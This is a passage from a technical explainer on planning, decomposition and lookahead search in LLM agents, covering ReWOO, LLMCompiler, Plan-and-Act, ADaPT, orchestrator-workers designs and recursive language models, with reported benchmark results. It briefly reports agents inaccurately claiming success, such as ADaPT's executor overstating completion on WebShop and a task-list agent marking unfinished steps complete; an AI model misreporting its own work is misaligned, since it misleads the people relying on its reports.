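With ten tool calls, the loop reads 60,500 tokens, but only 8,000 are new. The other 52,500 cost as much as 5,250 would at full price. Caching therefore cuts the loop's cost from 5.5 times the plan's to 1.2 times. At 40 calls the loop still costs almost three times as much as the plan, because the discount shrinks the squared term without removing it. The discount also requires earlier text to stay unchanged. If the harness compacts the history into a summary, the summary costs full price on the next call.

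The ReWOO paper's costs, $19.59 per thousand HotpotQA questions for ReAct and $3.97 for ReWOO, predate these discounts. More recently, Otani and colleagues found that agents that wrote a full plan and replanned on failure used between a third and half as many tokens as step-by-step agents, at about the same accuracy. The difference in cost would be smaller than the difference in tokens wherever the step-by-step agent's history comes from a cache.

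### LLMCompiler: running independent steps together

ReWOO's plan is a list, and a list hides the fact that some steps do not have to wait for others. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, had the planner mark the dependencies. With some invented tool names, the headcount plan becomes:

```
$1 = headcount(Google)
$2 = owner(Instagram)
$3 = headcount($2)
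$4 = compare($1, $3)
```

The task fetching unit, which is ordinary code, starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready. Here it starts $1 and $2 together, and when $2 returns "Meta", it puts that result into $3 and starts $3. If every lookup takes two seconds, the three take four seconds rather than six. The longest chain of dependent calls sets the minimum waiting time, however many calls the plan contains. The planner can also send each step to the unit immediately after writing it, so the first calls run while the planner writes the rest.

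Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct in 2023, using OpenAI models of that time. They had found that ReAct often repeated calls or stopped too early, so they added prompt instructions to discourage both. The table compares LLMCompiler with this improved ReAct on the first two tests and with the original ReAct on ParallelQA. They do not report costs separately for each ReAct prompt.

| Test | ReAct accuracy (%) | LLMCompiler accuracy (%) | Speed-up | Cost reduction |
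|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, comparison questions (two parallel searches) | 62.5 | 62.0 | 1.8× | 3.4× |
| Movie recommendation (eight parallel searches) | 72.5 | 77.1 | 3.7× | 6.7× |
| ParallelQA (searches followed by calculations) | 89.1 | 89.4 | 2.2× | 4.7× |

Speed and cost improved greatly, but accuracy mostly rose only slightly. It rose more with a weaker open model, Llama 2 70B, which went from 59.6 to 68.1 per cent on ParallelQA. With ReAct, that model had repeated its calls on about a fifth of the questions.

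On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4 succeeded in 55.6 per cent of tasks with LLMCompiler and 35.2 per cent with ReAct. ReAct tended to buy something after looking at too few products. LLMCompiler had a tool that opened all ten or so products from a search and collected their details, which may account for much of the improvement. An agent choosing one step at a time could use such a tool too.

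In November 2023, while Kim and colleagues were finishing their work, OpenAI let its models request several tool calls in one output. This gave step-by-step agents part of the benefit that planners got from parallel calls. On movie recommendation, an agent using this feature was 2.8 times as fast as ReAct. But the model still has to be called again before each stage that depends on earlier results. It could request $1 and $2 together, but would have to read the result of $2 before requesting $3.

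### Training the planner

ReWOO and LLMCompiler prompted a general-purpose model to write plans. Xu and colleagues also trained a small model to write them, by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2,000 GPT-3.5 plans that had led to correct answers. As ReWOO's planner, the small model matched GPT-3.5 on three question-answering tests.

Websites are harder, since a planner that has never seen a site has no information about where its buttons are. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B as a planner and another as an executor. The planner writes steps in ordinary language. For the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", it writes one step to go to the Contributors section and a second to identify and follow the top contributor. The executor reads the page's HTML and turns each step into clicks and typing.

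The training plans came from attempts at real tasks, because a stronger model asked to invent plans could not see the websites and often wrote plans that did not fit them. An agent attempted many tasks, another model kept the attempts that seemed successful, and GPT-4o wrote a plan for each one, linking every step to the actions that had carried it out. A successful attempt gave on average eight examples for the executor but only one for the planner, so GPT-4o generated 10,000 similar pairs of request and plan, and later 5,000 more that resembled tasks the system had failed.

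The table shows the percentage of 165 tasks completed on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. Each row keeps the improvements of the rows above it, starting from the untrained planner.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct-style agent) | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained planner | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained on the benchmark's own plans | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| Plus plans from the collected attempts | 24.2 | 30.3 |
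| Plus 10,000 generated plans | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| Plus 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| Plus replanning after every step | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Plus written reasoning before each output | not tested | 57.6 |

Adding an untrained planner to a trained executor lowered its score by 13 points, so a bad plan can be worse than no plan. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that plans that did not fit the websites confused the executor. But with a good planner that replanned at every step, an untrained executor scored 44.2 per cent, higher than a trained agent with no planner.

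### How a fixed plan breaks

A planner that has not observed anything has to guess what the tools will return. Xu and colleagues describe plans that look up a person on Wikipedia and then extract the person's age from the result. If the text does not give an age, the second step has no age to extract. The headcount plan has the same weakness. In the ReAct run in the previous section, the first search returned only the opening sentences of Google's article, without a headcount, so the agent searched further down the page. In the ReWOO plan, the line that produces #E2 would run anyway, and the model might invent a number.

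Sometimes the planner knows too little to write a useful plan. Xu and colleagues give the example of an ALFWorld game in which the agent has to put a vase in a safe. The opening description lists 27 places, including drawers, shelves and cabinets, but not which one holds a vase. A plan written in advance would have to search all of them, while an agent that looks as it goes can stop at the first vase.

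Conditions can also change after the plan is written. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that deliberately causes such changes. It can make a tool time out, corrupt a result, end a login session, or alter the task itself, for example by moving a deadline halfway through. A system that never revises its plan would keep working to the old deadline.

The executor seldom corrects these problems. Ordinary code cannot judge whether a step still makes sense. A model acting as executor is usually told to follow the plan, and Erdogan and colleagues found that with a fixed plan it may carry on blindly after a search returns nothing. It can repair the plan only if the system lets it question the steps.

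### When to replan

All these failures involve information that arrives after the planner has finished, so the obvious remedy is to call the planner again, though designers disagree about when to do so.

Replanning after every step lets the agent respond soonest to what it finds. In Plan-and-Act, this raised the trained executor's score from 43.6 to 53.9 per cent, or about 17 more tasks out of 165, though some of that gain may come from the additional replanning examples in the planner's training. The revised plan also works as a memory. After the executor has opened the Contributors page, the planner can replace "identify the top contributor" with that person's name, so later steps no longer depend on the old page. But replanning adds a model call at every step, which removes much of the saving that made planning attractive. Erdogan and colleagues call this inefficient and suggest letting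 the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

Replanning only on failure takes less compute. Otani and colleagues replanned when a tool call failed, which for their database questions meant that it returned no valid result. They argue that fixed plans got a reputation for brittleness partly because many earlier studies gave them no way to recover. But this method misses errors that don't make a tool call fail. If the plan's fourth step returns Microsoft as Instagram's owner, no later call fails, so the agent doesn't replan.

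LLMCompiler can replan once it has all the results from a batch of steps. This suits tasks in which those results determine what the next steps should be, so the planner can't write the full plan at the start.

Other systems try to catch less obvious errors. In C-World, the planner breaks the task into a graph of subgoals. After each step it marks the current subgoal as complete or pending, and it sends corrective feedback if the executor strays or gets stuck. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has the planner and the executor each report how they interpret the current observation. If the interpretations conflict, both must re-examine the observation before the proposed action runs, and the prompt tells them that neither interpretation is assumed to be correct. This can reveal a mistake that one of them made, but not one that they share.

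| When the planner revises | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | ReWOO | Any wrong guess stays in the plan, and only the solver can discount it |
| When a tool call fails | Otani and colleagues | A wrong result in a valid form goes unnoticed |
| After a batch of steps | LLMCompiler | Steps within the batch may rest on an early error |
| After every step | Plan-and-Act | Higher cost, and the planner may misjudge the situation |
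| When planner and executor disagree | *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* | Both may make the same mistake |

Frequent replanning does not guarantee recovery from errors. The planner in *Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) updated its plan at every step and was told not to repeat failed actions. In one shopping task, however, the executor opened the wrong page and the planner kept issuing the same subgoal. An external check can prompt the planner to revise its plan when rereading the same context may not.

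### Which part needs the stronger model

When the planner and executor are separate, developers can give them different models. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues studied how to divide computing power, using a system with three parts. The planner sets the next subgoal, the actor chooses the click or keystroke, and a memory manager retrieves notes from earlier successful runs. They tested the system on live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

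They used larger and larger models for one part at a time, from a 3-billion-parameter model up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept the other parts fixed. They fitted the line *y* = α log(*x*) + β, where *y* is the success rate and *x* is the model's size. A larger α means success rises faster as the model grows.

| Part enlarged | α | Share of variation the line explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16.0 | 0.82 |
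| Actor | 12.0 | 0.76 |
| Memory manager | 5.6 | 0.89 |
| All three | 15.6 | 0.58 |

Enlarging the planner alone helped about as much as enlarging every component. Wu and colleagues conclude that the planner is the main bottleneck, which is plausible for the systems they tested. But the actor's coefficient is three quarters of the planner's, so a developer would not want to make the actor too small. The fits also rest on only a few model sizes, and the sizes of the closed models are estimates because the companies behind them do not publish them.

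Training gave a similar but less consistent result. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the planner alone, the actor alone, or both together as one shared model. Training only the planner gave the best success rate on Amazon tasks (68.3 per cent, against 48.8 for each alternative) and on a recipe site. All three tied on Google Maps, and joint training did best on Coursera, a site for online courses, by 42.9 to 38.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues think joint training suffered because one model had to learn two conflicting roles.

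Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, had success with the kind of joint training that did worse for Wu and colleagues. One model plays both roles, but in separate contexts. The planner's context contains only the question and a list of past subtasks with their short results. The executor starts from a single subtask, searches, reads the documents and returns a summary. Because the raw documents never reach the planner, *m* in the cost formula above is much smaller for the planner's part of the work, though a summary can leave out something the planner needs.

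Liu and colleagues argue that developers cannot get the same result just by deleting old documents from an ordinary agent's history, because the resulting contexts would be unlike any in the model's training. They report accuracy up to 6 per cent better than earlier methods on questions that need several searches. Their tasks involve searching text rather than clicking through websites, which may explain why sharing one model worked better.

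The need for a separate planner seems to shrink as models improve. In tests by Wu and colleagues, splitting the work between a planner and an actor raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 12.3 to 40.6 per cent and GPT-4o's from 20.4 to 44.2, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 36.0 to 40.7. The single models worked from screenshots with a simple prompt, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that agents with fuller harnesses score much higher on these websites.

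C-World supports this. Xi and colleagues tested nine leading models on long tasks that draw on a library of 5,571 tools. All nine planned well but were weaker at execution, where they most often neglected one of the task's constraints, such as a required source or a trade-off the user had asked for. The two papers disagree about the bottleneck, but they largely study different models. A small model may benefit most from a better planner, while a leading model already writes a sensible plan and then fails to meet some of its conditions.

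### Plans in coding agents

Coding agents combine a written plan with a step-by-step loop. In 2025, Anthropic added a plan mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the agent reads the relevant files and proposes a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves. This avoids the worst weakness of ReWOO, because the agent reads the code before planning. It also lets the user catch a wrong assumption before it leads to changes across many files.

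Once work begins, the agent usually keeps a task list. Codex does this with a tool called `update_plan`. The model submits a list of short steps, each marked pending, in progress or completed, and resubmits the list as the work moves on. In instructions published in 2025, OpenAI told Codex to keep exactly one step in progress at a time and discouraged plans for simple jobs.

The Codex harness shows this list to the user, and the list remains in the context, where the model can read it when choosing its next action. Unlike LLMCompiler's task fetching unit, the harness does not run the steps. The list serves much the same purpose as the thoughts in ReAct's ALFWorld runs, which tracked the goal and the remaining work. The model can change the list whenever an observation makes that necessary, without a separate trigger. But it can also mark a step as completed when it isn't, and only a check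 such as a test run would reveal the error.

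## Decomposition: splitting a task into smaller tasks

One agent works through all the steps of a plan, such as a coding agent's task list, with the whole history in its context. Decomposition divides the task into separate problems, each with its own input and output and often its own context. ReWOO's `LLM` workers were a small example, since each read only the text in its brackets.

An agent following a plan can look back from step 5 and notice a mistake in step 2, but a model solving one part of a decomposed task has only the text the system passes to it. This restriction keeps out irrelevant material and errors from other parts, but it can also keep out something the model needs.

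### Feeding each answer into the next question

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduces a two-stage method meant to help models solve problems harder than the worked examples in their prompts. The model first breaks the problem into a list of easier questions. It then answers them in order, ending with the original problem, and each prompt includes all the earlier questions and answers.

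One test asked the model to join the last letters of the words in a list. For "think, machine, learning", the model works on "think", then "think, machine", then the full list. Once it has "ke" for the first two words, it only has to add the "g" of "learning". The examples in the prompt had at most three words, and the table shows the percentage of longer lists that a GPT-3 model got right.

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
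|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

Giving chain of thought eight examples instead of two raised its score on 12-word lists only to 38.4 per cent, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the gap.

In most of the remaining mistakes, the model dropped or duplicated letters when joining them, for example turning "dte" plus "w" into "dte". It rarely picked a wrong last letter. On SCAN, a test of translating commands into sequences of actions, least-to-most prompting got 99.7 per cent right and chain of thought got 16.2 per cent. In seven of the 13 least-to-most failures, the model treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order.

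### Giving each part its own solver

Least-to-most prompting still uses one growing context, so a wrong answer stays in the context for every later question. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of sub-task a separate solver, called a handler. A handler can be a model with its own worked examples, a further decomposition, or an ordinary program such as a search engine. A model called the decomposer writes the next question and names the handler for it. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes the question to that handler and returns the answer.

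To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the decomposer sends the name to a handler that splits text into words, then uses a second handler to get the first letter of each word and a third to join "J" and "R". It receives each answer before generating the next question, so it doesn't need the full list of sub-tasks at the start.

Developers can test and replace a handler without changing the others. Khot and colleagues found that their GPT-3 model struggled to pick out the letter at a given position in a word. They replaced that handler with two easier steps, one that numbers the letters and one that picks the letter with the right number, and kept the rest of the system the same. A handler can also call itself. To reverse a long list, one of their handlers repeatedly halved it until the pieces were short enough for the model to reverse reliably.

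The separate handlers also did better than a single chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out the same procedure in full. Since the steps were the same, the advantage probably came from giving each handler its own examples and only its own input. The evidence is limited to a toy task and a 2022 model.

### Splitting only after a failure

Both methods split every problem, even one the model could have solved directly. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, let the executor, a ReAct agent, attempt the whole task first. A planner splits the task only if the executor fails, and the same rule then applies to each part:

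```
function adapt(task, depth):            # starts with depth = 1
    if depth > depth_limit:
        return failed
    if executor(task) reports "task completed":
        return completed
    subtasks, operator = planner(task)
    if operator is AND:
        run adapt(subtask, depth + 1) on each subtask in order
        return completed if all of them completed, otherwise failed
    if operator is OR:
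        run adapt(subtask, depth + 1) on each until one completes
        return completed if one did, otherwise failed
```

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk and the executor fails. The planner splits the task into three sub-tasks joined by AND: find a mug, clean it, and put it on the desk. If the executor then can't find a mug, the planner splits only that sub-task, into looking on the countertop OR in the cabinet OR in the drawer. The planner doesn't have to guess in advance which part will be hard.

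Prasad and colleagues tested the rule in 2023 with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, WebShop and TextCraft. They built TextCraft, a game in which the agent crafts Minecraft items and may have to craft the ingredients first. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Plan once, then execute | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
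| ReAct with several attempts | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Reflexion (retry the whole task after a written critique) | 57.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

ADaPT made about as many model calls as the two retrying methods, so extra computation doesn't account for its lead over them. It helped more on harder tasks. On TextCraft items whose recipes were two levels deep, it raised success from ReAct's 26.9 per cent to 78.2, and on three-level recipes from 1.8 to 38.7. ADaPT also split tasks into more levels when recipes were deeper, without being told how deep they were. On WebShop, a fixed split made in advance did worse than no split. These scores come from a single run per method on an old model, but most of the gaps are large.

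ADaPT's rule depends on the executor correctly reporting whether it succeeded. When the executor wrongly reports success, ADaPT stops splitting the task and the failure goes uncorrected. The executor's reports were only slightly too optimistic on ALFWorld and TextCraft, but on WebShop, where a product can match some requirements and miss others, its reported success rate was over 30 points higher than the rate the environment measured. An external check of the purchase against the request would make the rule more reliable.

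### A lead model and its workers

In the orchestrator-workers design, a lead model decides at run time which sub-tasks a problem needs, delegates them to other model calls, and combines the results. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) recommends it for problems whose sub-tasks are hard to predict. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product based on this design, in which a lead agent plans the research and starts several search agents in parallel.

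Each worker starts with a fresh context, which keeps its prompts short. Suppose a research task needs 40 tool calls. With the token counts assumed in the previous section (3,000 for the fixed part of the prompt and 500 per call), a single loop reads a total of 533,000 tokens, and its last prompt is 23,000 tokens long. Four workers making ten calls each read a total of 242,000 tokens, and no prompt exceeds 8,000. With caching, the single loop costs the equivalent of 74,000 tokens at full price and the workers cost the equivalent of 53,000, so the workers' cost advantage is smaller. The lead's own calls add to the workers' total.

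The isolation also limits how far an error spreads. If one worker reads an outdated page, that page never enters another worker's context. But the lead receives only the workers' reports, so it may have no way to tell that one of them relies on an outdated page.

The quality of the split now depends on the instructions the lead writes. For the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, a good split has two workers:

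| Worker | Instruction | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| A | Find how many employees Google has. | The number, its date and its source |
| B | Find which company owns Instagram, then how many employees that company has. | The company's name, the number, its date and its source |

The only dependency is that worker B must identify the owner before looking up the owner's headcount, so the workers can run at the same time. The lead only has to compare two numbers.

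A bad split looks just as tidy:

| Worker | Instruction | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| A | Find how many employees Google has. | A number |
| B | Find which company owns Instagram. | A name |
| C | Find how many employees the parent company has, for a comparison with Google. | A number |

If all three run at once, worker C starts without the parent company's name. It might reasonably look up Alphabet, Google's parent company. The lead then receives "Meta" and two plausible headcounts, and compares Google's staff with Alphabet's. No worker can correct this, because each has followed its instructions and none has the original question. In LLMCompiler, code would have delayed the third call until the owner's name arrived, but here nothing enforces a dependency that the lead leaves out of its written instructions.

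If worker C had to name the company, the lead could see "Alphabet" next to "Meta" and notice the conflict. Even the good split can produce a wrong comparison if the workers count different things. For example, worker A might count only full-time staff while worker B includes contractors. Both numbers could then be correct but not comparable.

Anthropic ran into similar problems. Without detailed task descriptions, workers "duplicate work, leave gaps, or fail to find necessary information", as the company is quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*. Early versions of the lead agent also started 50 workers for simple queries. In passages that Willison quotes, Anthropic says every worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because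 the system cuts off its context at 200,000 tokens and the plan could otherwise be lost.

### Calling copies of the same model

A task's input may be too long for one context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the prompt. The main model, or root, is given only a short description of the input, such as its length and opening words. It writes code that splits the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and stores the results in more variables. One line of code can start thousands of calls in a loop, whereas a lead model that delegates in prose has to write out every instruction.

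Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root model and GPT-5-mini for the calls it made. In BrowseComp-Plus, the answer is spread across a few of 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG requires a judgement about almost every line of a 131,000-token input, and OOLONG-Pairs requires one about almost every pair of entries in a shorter input. At a recursion depth of 1, the root calls ordinary models. At greater depths, the models it calls can split their own pieces further. The table gives scores out of 100.

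| System | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the input in its prompt | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Input stored as a variable, no model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursion depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursion depth 2 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursion depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all the gain came from keeping the input outside the context. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file, scored 94. Splitting the reading among model calls mattered more when the answer depended on every line. Code can search for a keyword but can't judge what a sentence means, so without those calls the root model had to rely on crude rules.

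How a task was split had a large effect. Agents often recovered from a poor first attempt at splitting OOLONG tasks, but that attempt still influenced the final score. In another experiment, on long chains of interdependent problems, GPT-5.2 solved 26 per cent of the mathematics problems directly and only 5.6 per cent when run as a recursive model. When the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems, it solved 32 per cent. Without the hints, the model could evidently solve many of the parts but divided the work badly.

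More levels don't help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on OOLONG at depth 1 and 26 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute its decline at greater depths to syntax errors in its code, which became a problem in the calls as well as in the root.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the study with two other open models. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 was right every time without recursion, 85 per cent of the time at depth 1 and 70 per cent at depth 2. Its average time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. On OOLONG, recursion at depth 1 lowered Kimi K2's score from 86.6 to 60 and raised DeepSeek's from 0 to 42.1. But Wang notes that DeepSeek had found the answers without recursion and scored 0 because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Each condition had only 20 questions and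 one run.

In one of Wang's failed runs, the question was about "magic numbers" in the supplied text. At depth 2 the system answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A model that had the question but not the text would likely give that answer, so the run is a plausible example of information lost at a handoff.

Some researchers build the call to a sub-task into the model's own reasoning. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a special marker opens a new context for a subproblem, and only the answer goes back to the context that made the call. By that paper's definition, the whole computation produces no answer if any one call fails to produce one. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) partly remedies the loss of information between calls. When the parent task calls the same sub-task again,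 the sub-task continues from its earlier history, so the parent can ask a follow-up question without explaining everything again.

### Which level fails

A decomposed system can fail because the split is wrong or because the model can't carry out a part. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, separated these causes on 104 tasks on live websites. They gave the executor sub-goals based on experts' annotations, so that failures would come mostly from execution. With these plans, GPT-5-nano completed all the sub-goals in 38.5 per cent of tasks and succeeded in 36.4 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 29.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3 per cent.

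Most of GPT-5-nano's failures therefore had little to do with how the task was split. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open an address directly, the page did not exist 32 per cent of the time. A better planner can't fix these mistakes. However, the models were small and cheap, and GPT-5-nano also judged whether each task had succeeded, with manual checks on only a sample.

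Wu and colleagues found that the planner is the main bottleneck for web agents, but they measured which part gains most from a larger model, while Aghzal and colleagues measured how much failure remains when the plan is good. Both findings can be true, since improving the planner may be the best use of extra computing power even though most tasks would still fail in execution.

Aghzal and colleagues also compared the experts' plans with plans that GPT-5-nano wrote in ordinary language and in PDDL, a formal planning language. In PDDL, as in STRIPS, each step is defined by what it requires and what it changes.

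| Plan | Sub-goals per task | Actions per task | Expert steps split into smaller ones | Steps with no expert counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.0 | 7.1 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Model, ordinary language | 5.5 | 11.9 | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Model, PDDL | 4.4 | 8.9 | 22.7% | 15.4% |

When it planned in ordinary language, the model left out only 4.2 per cent of the expert steps, but it split tasks too finely and added unnecessary steps. Planning in PDDL reduced both faults, and the executor did almost as well with PDDL plans as with the experts' plans. When a sub-goal was too hard, splitting it made it achievable about 70 per cent of the time, but splitting could hurt when the sub-goal was already compact. These results support ADaPT's rule of splitting only after a failure.

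One round of replanning also raised success substantially, even though the revised plans looked less like the experts' plans. By then the planner had seen the website, and its new steps suited the site better.

### How finely to split

In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of finer splitting by running the same agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with workflows of 1 to 10 sub-goals. The pass rate rose up to six sub-goals and then fell.

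The explanation compares the size of each sub-goal with the agent's progress per action. Suppose a task needs 100 units of progress, each action produces 8 to 12 units, and the agent may take at most five actions per sub-goal and miss its target by at most 2 units. The agent can't reach a single sub-goal of 100, because five actions produce at most 60 units. Four sub-goals of 25 are manageable, since three actions produce between 24 and 36 units. Twenty sub-goals of 5 fail because even the smallest action overshoots by 3 units.

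Every extra sub-goal also adds a chance of failure. In simplified form, their bound on the probability of success is

P(success) ≤ exp(−Σₜ (ηₜ + *g*ₜ)),

where ηₜ is the unavoidable cost of sub-goal *t* and *g*ₜ is a penalty for a sub-goal of the wrong size. Even with no penalty, a cost of 0.05 per sub-goal caps success at 74 per cent for six sub-goals and 61 per cent for ten. Very fine splits can still work if something checks each piece, as in a 2025 run of over a million steps with a vote on every step.

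Chen and colleagues draw on this study to argue that the right amount of splitting depends on how uncertain the task is. The study's theory suggests that it depends at least as much on the agent's ability. In its simulations, stronger agents did best when the harness prescribed fewer stages, so a split that suits one model may be too fine for a stronger successor. The sub-goals also shared a single history, so each additional stage added overhead without giving the agent a clean context. Separate workers might therefore tolerate a split into more than six sub-goals, though their handoffs would add overhead too.

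Wang, Li and colleagues also tried prescribing only the beginning of a task. In one Terminal-Bench job, an agent given a full ten-step workflow kept revising its intermediate decisions and never reached a solution. Given only the first three steps (read the inputs, identify the feasible sizes, select the shared shapes), it planned the rest itself and finished. This was a single task, but the approach resembles how a coding agent uses a plan it can change as it works.

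## Lookahead and search: comparing outcomes before choosing a step

An agent that has divided a task well still has to choose each step, and in the designs described so far it usually does so without working out where the alternatives would lead. Search methods generate several possible steps, estimate what would follow from each, and then choose one.

### How a sensible step can lead to a dead end

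Suppose an agent must find how many people Instagram's parent company employs. It searches a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as named links between things, starting at the entry for Instagram. A model scores each link by how well it fits the question, and the agent follows the highest-scoring link. The scores here are invented.

| Link from Instagram | Score | Where it leads | Best outcome from there |
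|---|---|---|---|
| employees, latest count | 0.9 | A number with no further links | The wrong company's headcount |
| employees, earlier count | 0.8 | A number with no further links | The wrong company's headcount |
| owned by | 0.6 | Meta, which has its own "employees" link | The right answer |
| founded by | 0.2 | Two people | Nothing useful |

A high score for the "employees" link is reasonable because the question asks for a number of employees. But that link leads to Instagram's own headcount, and the agent can't continue from there. "Owned by" scores lower because the owner's name is only a step towards the answer.

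Keeping several paths open may not help. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial paths at once and keeps those with the highest total scores. A beam of two would keep both employee counts and drop "owned by". A beam of three would also keep "owned by", unless Instagram's entry listed headcounts for three different years. Lookahead solves the problem because an agent that simulates each link plus one further move finds that only "owned by" leads to the parent company's headcount.

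### Step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning breaks down on long tasks for this reason. In their model, a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*) gives the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Each transition earns a reward, and the agent's return is the sum of its rewards. They treat a reasoning agent as a greedy policy:

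π(*s*) = argmaxₐ *û*(*s*, *a*),

where *û*(*s*, *a*) is the score the agent gives to an action in its present state. The agent takes the highest-scoring action, whatever comes later. They prove three propositions about this policy:

- Greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad (Proposition 3.1). Take any score that ranks action *a* above action *b* in some state. Then build an environment in which *a* leads to a dead end worth nothing, while *b* leads to a state whose next move earns a reward *M*. The greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns *M*, which can be as large as one likes.
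- A wider beam does not cure this (Proposition 3.2). For a beam that keeps *B* paths, add *B* + 1 decoy actions that score 1 and lead nowhere, and one good action that scores 0. The decoys fill the beam after the first move, so the search drops the good path before its reward appears.
- One step of true lookahead can cure it (Proposition 3.3). In the environment built for Proposition 3.1, a policy that simulates each action together with the move after it finds a total of 0 for *a* and *M* for *b*, and chooses *b*.

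Lookahead has the same weakness beyond its own depth. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues construct a task in which each reward comes one move beyond the *k* moves an agent simulates, counting the action under consideration. Over *H* steps, the agent can lose at least *R* × ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋, where *R* is the largest single reward. On a 31-step task, an agent looking two moves ahead could miss ten rewards, and one looking five ahead could miss five.

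These propositions are worst-case results. Each proof fixes the score and then constructs an environment to defeat it, so the propositions do not establish how often a real agent meets such an environment. They also allow scores that do not reflect the future. If *û*(*s*, *a*) equalled the highest total reward obtainable after action *a*, the greedy policy would be optimal. A model would avoid the trap in the table if it scored "owned by" highly because it would need the owner's name first. The argument therefore depends on how much a model already accounts for the future when it judges the next step.

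### Traps in knowledge-graph questions

Wang and colleagues tested this on three sets of knowledge-graph questions, CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA. They gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They compared greedy choice, beam search with eight paths, and a two-move lookahead, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On CWQ and WebQSP, as the path to the answer grew longer, accuracy fell quickly with greedy choice and beam search and more slowly with lookahead.

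They also marked some first actions as traps. A trap ranks near the top by immediate score but makes the answer unreachable or much further away, while at least one other first action leads to the answer. The table averages results over the three question sets and includes FLARE, their own search method.

| Strategy | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Reached the answer after a first error |
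|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-move lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Greedy choice has a high trap rate partly by definition, because an action counts as a trap only if it scores well step by step. The early errors are also less surprising given that WebQSP questions need only one or two links and CWQ questions typically two to four. The differences in recovery are more informative. Greedy choice and beam search rarely recovered from an early error, whereas lookahead often recovered wherever in the run the first error occurred. FLARE still failed to reach the answer in about 70 per cent of the runs in which it made an error.

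In another test, Wang and colleagues chose the first action themselves. All the strategies performed equally well after a correct action and failed after a trap. They give no figures, but the result suggests that most of lookahead's advantage on these questions comes from the first choice. The test is weaker evidence about recovery in general, because a trap can make the answer unreachable for any strategy. Ordinary first errors were milder, since lookahead recovered from more than a fifth of them.

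### How FLARE searches

FLARE uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. Before each real action, it runs 16 simulations, each with four stages:

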